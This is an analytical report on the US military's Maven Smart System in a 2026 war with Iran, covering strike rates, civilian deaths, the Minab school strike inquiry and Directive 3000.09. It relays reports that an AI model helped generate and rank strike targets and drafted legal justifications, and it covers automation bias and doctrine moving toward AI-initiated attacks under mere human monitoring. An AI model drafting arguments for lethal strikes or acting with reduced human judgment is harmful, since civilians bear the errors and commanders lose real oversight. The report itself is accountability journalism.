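Even six and a half is probably too high, because a "target" in the Iran count seems to be small. Cooper said US forces had used more than 2,000 munitions on more than 2,000 targets, or roughly one each. In 2003 the coalition used about three munitions for every two aim points, according to *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the Air Force's statistical report on the war. If one weapon was usually enough for an Iranian target, many of these targets were probably single buildings, launchers or ships. The fairer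 comparison would then be with the thousand aim points of 1991, and that comparison shows hardly any increase.

US commanders have made a more modest claim. Cooper said the opening phase was nearly twice the size of the one in 2003, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation had delivered "twice the air power of shock and awe."

CSIS may have been thinking of the anonymous official's estimate of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A gain that large is quite possible in analysts' work, but it would not show up in the number of targets struck per day. Forces in earlier wars also did not always strike as many targets as they could have. Lt. Gen. Michael Moseley, who ran the 2003 air campaign, said the coalition held back some targets at the start because of how the war began and where its ground forces were.

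### Aircraft, munitions, staff and planning

CENTCOM's 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen is the clearest sign that software does not set the pace of strikes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 52 days, a little under 20 a day, according to Airwars. CENTCOM already had MSS. A year later, it struck as many targets in Iran in one day. MSS had improved in the meantime, but not nearly enough to explain a fiftyfold increase. The United States had chosen a much larger war, with a longer list of targets and more aircraft to attack them.

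The number of strikes has also stayed close to the number of combat flights, with or without MSS. On the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects*, coalition aircraft flew about 1,300 offensive sorties and hit over 1,000 aim points. In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq War, according to the Air Force report, fighters and bombers flew about 20,700 sorties and the coalition struck about 19,900 aim points. After 29 days in Iran, CENTCOM reported over 11,000 combat flights and over 11,000 targets. The definitions surely differ, and in Iran ships and ground launchers also fired missiles. But about one strike per flight in all three wars suggests that the supply of aircraft and crews limited strikes more than the supply of targets did.

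The 2003 campaign in Iraq was also faster on average. Its 19,900 aim points come to about 28 an hour, twice the rate in Iran. But nearly four-fifths of them were for attacks on Iraqi ground forces, which pilots and troops on the spot often found themselves. The other 4,300 or so come to six an hour. The rate in Iran, 14 an hour, is more than double that, which would be a real gain if those 2003 targets are comparable to the ones in Iran.

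Staff numbers might show a gain that is not visible in strike counts. The Air Force report's figure of 672 people in the 2003 air operations center is from before the war. By 21 March the center had 1,966, which is probably the origin of the "two thousand staff members" with whom the XVIII Airborne Corps compared its 20. They ran an air war with 1,801 aircraft, including refueling, rescue and transport. Nobody has published how many people did the same work for the Iran campaign, so the number of targets per person cannot be calculated.

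The 2003 Iraq war also followed long preparation. Moseley said in April 2003 that there had been "more preparation, pre-hostilities, than perhaps some people realize," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq* (Garamone, 2003) reported that on 24 March 2003, only 200 of more than 800 strike sorties went to preplanned targets, and the rest went to emerging ones. A similar breakdown for the Iran war would be the most useful figure the Pentagon could release, because MSS should save the most time on targets that appear during the fighting.

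### What MSS contributed

Officials have given few specifics. Stanley told the conference in September that Maven had helped US forces strike the 13,000 targets, but he did not say how many of them Maven had found. "That's data-centric warfare," he said, and he called the result "magic on the battlefield," according to Harper. He also said that troops who receive the software rebuild their procedures around it. This is plausible, and it would make the software's own effect even harder to isolate.

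Most of the detail comes from The Washington Post's anonymous sources. Military Times, citing the Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Truthout's *Israel Has Dropped 4K Bombs on Iran, Surpassing 12-Day War* relays the Post's account that staff used Maven with Claude to generate targets and rank them by importance. One source said this had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations."

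This seems to conflict with a target list that took years to compile. Both accounts could be true if the software mainly produced or updated coordinates for places already on the list, such as a missile launcher that had moved to another part of its base. In that case, people had long ago decided that the site was worth attacking, and the software only had to get the location right. Both could also be true if several hundred of the targets were new, but then somebody had to judge within hours whether each place was a lawful target. The published accounts do not show which case was more common.

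Military Times also writes that Claude drafted legal justifications for the strikes, but gives no source. If this is true, a lawyer reviewing a target might have started from an AI-written argument for attacking it. This could have saved the lawyer some writing, or made the lawyer less likely to object.

### Civilian deaths

The best available estimate of civilian deaths covers 28 February to 23 March. Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), a monitoring group, recorded at least 1,443 civilians killed by US and Israeli air strikes in that period, including at least 217 children. CIVIC's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a brief written with HRA and Airwars, describes these figures as verified minimums that are expected to rise. Airwars separately documented at least 130 incidents of civilian harm in the same period. One strike, on a school in Minab on the first day, killed at least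 168 people.

The estimate does not separate American strikes from Israeli ones, and Israel does its targeting with its own systems. It also cannot show whether MSS made the campaign more or less dangerous for civilians. HRA's minimum is less than one death for every ten targets the two countries struck. Airwars counted at least 258 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign in Yemen, or about one for every four targets. These ratios do not show that the newer campaign was safer, because the two counts come from different groups using different methods, a "target" may not mean the same thing in both, and investigators need time to confirm deaths in a country at war.

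Airwars found that the strikes shown on a rough US map of the campaign's first days were concentrated in Iran's most heavily populated areas. The number of deaths also depends on the kind of target, the rules of engagement and the quality of the intelligence.

The military now has fewer people to investigate civilian casualties. Shortly before the war, Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times. One person could not investigate 130 incidents quickly or check 13,000 strikes.

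### The figures missing from the count

A count of targets struck leaves out rejected nominations. If staff considered 14,000 nominations to arrive at 13,000 strikes, they turned down about 7 percent. If they considered 60,000, they turned down 78 percent, which would suggest much more active review or much worse nominations. The Pentagon could release the number of nominations, as it did after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 30,542 aim points nominated and 25,240 that reached the coalition's priority list. About one in six did not make the list, though staff may have dropped some of those as duplicates or postponed them.

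CENTCOM has also not published how long anyone spent reviewing a target, or how many strikes hit the wrong place. Some errors become public only through leaks. In September, CNN reported that Special Operations Command had produced an intelligence report, partly written with AI, that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying material for Iran's nuclear program. Planes had taken off for an operation to intercept the ship before someone discovered the mistake. No public evidence connects the intelligence report with Maven.

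Finally, there is no comparison with similar work done without the software. CENTCOM could look for one in its records, for example by comparing targets that Maven detected with targets that analysts found first, on how long each took and how often each proved wrong. Its answer about al-Rawi suggests that it did not keep the necessary records in 2024.

No public report through December 2026 appears to describe the use of MSS in another campaign. Stanley gave the latest official account on 22 September, when he repeated the total CENTCOM had published on 6 April.

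## The investigation of the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and said they could share only some of what they knew. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's September report as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

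The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites the provincial governor as saying that the missiles struck at about 10:45 in the morning. Satellite images show precise hits on the school and at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings, according to TribLive. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the strikes "picture perfect." UN investigators also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the error lay in choosing the building as a target rather than in the missiles' accuracy.

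### Counts of the dead

In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports as the total. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports it as the number of children killed, along with 14 adults. The introduction to Mohammadi (2026), in *The Children of Minab*, also gives 168 as the total but counts only 110 students among the dead.

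The most detailed official count is the Minab prosecutor's, from early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor listed 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician at a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. On his list, 73 of the students were boys, although many reports describe a girls' school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports an independent count that differs from the prosecutor's by one.

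| Who counted | Total killed | Children or students | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most | Oman Observer |
| Iranian state media, first version | 168 | most | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media, second version | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Femena, introducing an Iranian newspaper's report | 168 | 110 | Mohammadi |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
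| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Bloomberg | over 150 | at least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The counts of 156 and 157 deserve the most weight, because they come from separate investigators and the prosecutor's list specifies who the victims were. The UN's figures are consistent with both counts. Its investigators attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, including 22 in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

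### An old entry in the target database

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that further walls and separate entrances seem to have been finished by 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had its own website.

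At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

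That database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. If an analyst sees a new wall in a photograph and writes "possible school" in a separate tool, the MIDB entry still describes a naval facility. A planner who opens that entry years later will not see the comment unless he checks the other tool, which he has no particular reason to do.

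According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred only in general terms to the thoroughness of its analysts. The intelligence agencies had set up faster updates for critical database entries after the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, but those updates did not reach the entry for the Minab site.

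The age of the imagery explains less than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. These would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Unless the images were poor, they probably showed a school, and whoever viewed them either did not look closely or saw what the database entry had led them to expect.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a more careful check, in which a specialist compares satellite images from different dates for changes. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this check. Without it, reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

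### Planning the first day

The investigation's officials said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalizing targets. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. General Caine said that the attack followed months or years of planning, which is consistent with this account because a site can be on a target list for years and still get its last check in the final week, when every other site on the list needs one too.

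A single team working around the clock for three days would have had a little over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. CENTCOM surely had several teams, so the real average was longer, but nobody has published it. Four minutes is enough to confirm that a file is complete. It is probably enough to look up a building on a public map, though not to work out why the map and the file differ.

The Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. Staff entered the school site into MSS with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets," according to the Los Angeles Times. Preparing such lists, which includes checking how each target serves the operation's aims, had taken hours in past conflicts, but MSS reduced much of that work to several minutes.

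MSS seems to have helped recommend the site but did not discover it. No published account reports that recognition software mistook the school for a barracks, and the accuracy figures from 2024 have little bearing on the case. The officials do not specify whether the software ranked the site by itself or staff chose it with the software's help. In either case, the ranking started from a record that was already wrong, and a naval facility belonging to a priority enemy would deserve a high ranking.

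Some CENTCOM staff expected MSS to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why the staff expected this. An analyst who thinks the software checks the age of the data will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data is current. The software does no such check, so the absence of a warning is not evidence of the data's age.

Cohen reports for CNN that critical databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings. Two of his sources said commanders did so for "expediency," in the rush to supply targets. The messages said the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted," according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*.

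This is hard to reconcile with The New Indian Express's report that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high through every stage of review. The warnings may have gone to commanders and covered many targets at once, while lower-level reviewers each saw the file for one target, with a classification that appeared certain. If so, it would matter a great deal whether MSS displayed the warnings beside the targets, but no public account covers this.

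### The reviews that could have caught it

Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, was the step most likely to catch this error. The Decoder describes vetting as optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether the command started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

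Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. Vetting may therefore have suffered from a shortage of skilled people as well as time.

Vetting would have exposed the error only if it brought in new evidence, such as a recent photograph or the 2019 comment. Comparing the target file with MIDB would have shown only that the two agreed, since CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to Oman Observer. The lawyers were in a similar position. A Guard naval facility is normally a lawful target in a war with Iran, so a lawyer who accepted that description could have given legally sound advice based on a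 false account of what was there.

The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff might have assessed the site differently, because they map where civilians live and gather around a target, estimate how many may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had expanded this work after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, fewer than 20 people remained across several of these teams, and CENTCOM's team had one member.

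No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, according to the Los Angeles Times. The officials attributed the omission partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to leave the group out of planning and operations.

A review might not have saved the school. Even CENTCOM's former team of ten would have had about 100 targets each on the first day's list, so it would have had to review only the riskiest. But the school was less than 100 yards from the Guard's base, according to Military Times. Anyone mapping the civilians around the other six buildings would have had to look at the school's plot too, without assuming that it was a target.

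### Human error, software and the limits of one case

Former military officials told Semafor that people rather than AI were to blame, because people had maintained the data that MSS used. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike.

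These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. The school looked like a target because of the old entry, and some staff may not have looked for the mistake because they relied on MSS. Software can meet its contract and still leave users with a false idea of what it checks. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, and that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

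Palantir could perhaps have corrected that understanding. Several former senior officers now work for the company, some at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, where they help keep the software running. But published reporting does not establish what Palantir told users about stale data, or whether any users asked about it.

All of these sources also have something to protect. Palantir sells the software, the DIA maintains the database, and CENTCOM's commanders approved the strikes. The investigation's officials had access to the evidence, but readers cannot tell which offices they belong to. MSS user logs would help settle the matter because they could show who opened the file, for how long, and which images that person saw.

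The Minab case can show that a wrong record passed through the software and several human reviews, but not how often this happens or whether MSS makes it more common. Answering those questions would require knowing how many of the other 1,000 targets on the first day were based on records as old as this one, and how many of those records were wrong. CENTCOM does not seem to have checked. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) reports that in May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties outside Minab.

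The outcome without MSS is also uncertain. Slower staff work might have produced a shorter target list for the first day, but a supposed Guard naval facility could well have stayed on it. Analysts had looked at the building more than once without correcting its entry, presumably with more time than the planners had in February. This suggests that extra time would not have saved the school unless someone had used it to question the classification.

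If CNN's sources are right, the case for blaming haste is stronger, because commanders in less of a hurry could have heeded the warnings and ordered new vetting. The software's speed would then have been a minor factor compared with the decision to attack on schedule using intelligence that was marked as old in the military's own databases.

### The UN mission's legal finding

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that reports to the Human Rights Council, said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not legally binding. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence that anyone had used it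 for military purposes.

Most of the legal argument depends on what the attackers knew. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission said the United States had failed to do this and that the failure was worse than negligence. The mission concluded that the US had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object," according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

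CNN reports that commanders knew their intelligence needed new vetting and went ahead anyway, which, if true, would support the finding of recklessness. The finding would be weaker if everyone involved was highly confident in the classification, although the mission could reply that such confidence was unreasonable because the school had a website. Commanders could also have known that the list contained old intelligence without knowing that a particular building on it might be a school. The unpublished inquiry could show who received the warnings and how specific they were.

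Reuters also reports that, according to the UN report, the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim does not appear in the accounts of the Pentagon inquiry. If it is true, investigators have a second error to explain, because an outdated database entry can account for the attack on the building but not for a report that a particular man was inside.

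The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict and accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades." The State Department said it gave the report no credibility and noted that the administration had withdrawn from the council, according to Gulf News. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school. The mission had written to Washington three times without an answer, according to Shalev.

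Human Rights Watch had reached a similar legal view in March, after the first reports of the military's preliminary findings. Sarah Yager, its Washington director, said the strike violated the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake," even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of whether a strike hit and damaged its target. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage, according to Cohen.

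His sources disagree about the reason. One said that the Pentagon was "in damage control" and that the DIA could have done its review alongside the investigation. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies involved in the strike should not examine it. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA supplied the outdated data, but it does not explain why CENTCOM, which carried out the strike, could then hold the results.

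A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted its findings to the command in April. The official told CNN that the delay since then was because failures going back years had to be examined. Others said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with service members, including material that could have helped officers still planning strikes on Iran avoid the same mistake.

Public statements have been vague. According to Shalev, Cooper testified on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July President Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have played a part, but he also suggested that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated, and doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

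Soon after the strike, in March, 46 Democratic senators and then more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. The House members asked whether MSS had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 Democrats sent Hegseth another letter on 8 October. By then Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, had cited the strike and the cuts to civilian protection in a resolution to impeach Hegseth.

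In mid-October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Senate's draft defense bill seeks the report's release, and the House's draft would require the Pentagon to send it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little force while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing. No public account through early December appears to describe a release. Democrats have signaled that they will investigate the conduct of the war once they control Congress in 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

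### Central Command's changes to targeting

CENTCOM has changed its procedures without waiting for the investigation to be published. Together with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it has made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether people use a building for military or civilian purposes. CENTCOM has also added more open-source intelligence, which could include a school's website, and strengthened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

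These changes are well suited to the error at Minab. With them, the software might have compared the entry "naval facility" with a public map that showed a school, then flagged the conflict for an analyst to resolve. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

The number they missed is unknown. Since the developers built the checks after Minab, they presumably made sure the software would catch the Minab record, so a useful test would need other outdated entries, mixed with sound ones. CENTCOM would learn how many errors the software finds and how many sound records it wrongly flags. CENTCOM would also need to watch its analysts, because some of them already trusted MSS to catch stale data before it had these functions, and experiments on automation bias suggest that people check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

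MSS still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a clinic that MIDB lists as a barracks, an analyst can take the clinic off that day's target list, but the MIDB entry stays wrong until somebody changes it.

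## What US policy documents require of human judgment

Before the war with Iran, reviews by CENTCOM's civilian-protection staff were customary but not mandatory, and formal vetting was reportedly optional. Directive 3000.09, a binding Pentagon policy on human judgment, covers weapons, and MSS may not count as one. Officials cite the directive when journalists ask about AI in targeting.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the new version the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy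 change." Both descriptions are fair, because the Pentagon rewrote much of the text but kept the central requirement almost word for word from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

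A weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator selects its targets. It may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type of tank. An officer who fires at six tanks in a field has selected his targets, even if each missile picks its own tank. If he instead sends out a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone selects the targets. The table applies these definitions to some hypothetical weapons.

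| Weapon | Class under the directive | Special review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that an officer aims at one launcher | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missiles that home in on a tank formation an officer has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's defenses that fire at incoming missiles unless the crew stops them | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No, because of an exception for local defense |
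| Software that selects a distant launcher and fires unless an officer stops it | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Yes |

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, referred to "a human operator." The 2023 version refers only to "an operator," but the change has no effect because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

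The special review takes place twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The officials check whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the intended area and time, and whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers review the weapon separately.

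A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require a new review. For software on a 90-day development cycle like Scarlet Dragon's, someone might have to decide which updates were substantial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Horowitz stressed this in 2023, saying that it instead "lays out requirements".

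### A duty about design

The directive's central sentence requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This duty falls mainly on the people who develop and buy weapons, who must give officers the opportunity to use judgment. A weapon could meet this requirement by showing an officer good evidence and letting him reject a target, even if he approved every target without looking at the evidence.

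An officer who approves targets without looking could violate several other provisions. Anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Combatant commanders must use the weapon in a way that fits its design, its testing and its operators' training. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions an hour, or specifies what evidence an officer must see.

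The directive is more specific about the equipment. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or get further instructions from the operator. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which tasks the operator does and which the machine does. The relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

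### Why Washington chose "appropriate"

The United States explained its choice of words in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and that a computer may perform some of those functions better than a person.

If a dozen missiles were about to hit a ship within a minute and a sailor had to approve each defensive shot, some of the missiles would probably get through. The captain can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding that the threat is serious enough to switch on the automatic mode and that no airliners are nearby. The same arrangement would be much harder to justify for an attack on a house, because the people inside may change from hour to hour and a delay might do the attacker little harm.

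The US paper also distinguished judgment from manual control. It gave the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, because he reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes it recommends. By this reasoning, a person's approval of each strike does not by itself meet the American standard, so the standard demands more than "a human in the loop" in that respect. It is less strict about timing, because a commander may exercise judgment before launch and then let the weapon choose individual targets.

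This flexibility makes compliance hard to check. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive recognizes the value of human judgment, which it considers essential for complying with the law of war, but said that the 2023 revision had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. Liang (2026) also notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A commander may be right to tell his lawyer that 30 seconds was appropriate for one target and three hours for another, but the directive gives the lawyer little basis for checking.

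Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer "meaningful human control." They usually mean that a person should understand the weapon and the target area, have enough information and time to decide on an attack, and be able to stop it. This ties the human role more closely to individual attacks than the US standard does, and it would rule out some weapons that the directive permits. The US objection about the man with the button is weaker than it seems, because campaigners could reply that his control is not meaningful either. "Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate," and a rule using either word would still have to specify what the person must know and how much time he must have.

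### Whether the directive covers MSS

The directive applies to "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems." It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that finds a launcher. The 2023 version added to the 2012 list of exclusions autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The Pentagon may only have been stating the obvious, but the addition makes it harder to argue that the directive covers targeting software that cannot fire anything.

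The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon provides the best argument that it covers MSS. Such a weapon may automate several functions, including identifying potential targets, alerting operators to them and ranking the selected ones. Maven and MSS do much of this work. If the same software ran on a computer inside a rocket launcher, the directive would clearly apply to it.

But the definition covers "weapon systems that employ autonomy" for these functions, so the software has to belong to a weapon system. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines it broadly as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. MSS could count as related equipment when it sends a target to a HIMARS launcher.

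That reading probably goes too far. A HIMARS crew can receive targets by radio and fire, so the launcher is self-sufficient without MSS. If everything that gave the crew information counted as part of the weapon, the directive would also cover weather forecasts and the target database that listed the Minab school as a naval facility.

The directive's purpose, to reduce the chance of unintended attacks, is also an argument for applying it to targeting software, because faulty software can lead to the same deaths as a faulty missile. But Minab doesn't fit well under the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which refers to force against people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets." The officers at CENTCOM intended to hit that building, although they presumably did not intend to hit a school.

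Under the text, MSS is therefore probably not an autonomous weapon system as long as a person has to order each strike through it. If the Pentagon connected MSS to a weapon so that the software could choose a target and start the attack, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system, even if an officer could stop it.

Others also treat recommendation software as separate from weapons. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and listed autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems." The list suggests that he did not think "weapons" covered the recommendations but wanted the update to address them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions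 need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

If MSS were put under the present directive, the Pentagon would presumably class it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which would exempt it from the special review. The requirements for testing, training and controls would still apply. The requirement for controls bears directly on Minab, because some CENTCOM staff believed that MSS would flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. Controls that showed which checks the software performed and which it left to the analyst might have corrected that belief.

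### Rules for the people who use MSS

MSS users have to follow the law of armed conflict even if the directive does not cover the system. They must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, do everything feasible to verify a target, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander has these duties whether the target comes from MSS or from a scout.

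The law does not prescribe how long an analyst must spend on an image. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including how urgent the attack is and what other information is available. A crew about to come under rocket fire may have to rely on one image. Staff preparing a target for an attack three days later can usually look for a second source, and it would be hard to argue that checking a public map was not feasible.

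Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. A commander might require a senior officer's approval for any strike near a school, or two independent sources before an attack on a vehicle. Commanders can write such rules for a specific campaign, which makes the rules a more practical way to slow risky decisions than a directive on weapon design. Rules of engagement are usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell what CENTCOM required of the people who used MSS against Iran.

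Targeting doctrine describes how staff should vet, validate and approve a target. It is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which cover more than weapons, also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

A Defense Department official drew on several of these rules in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He said the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully, which is legally correct. But he also claimed, citing Directive 3000.09, that the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when it uses autonomous functions. That phrase does not appear in the directive, which explicitly allows weapons that attack without further human action. The official may have been describing what the military does in practice, but the directive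 does not require it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the military has not released it, and the only public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported on it in a 25 June article, which NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions." It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," which would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

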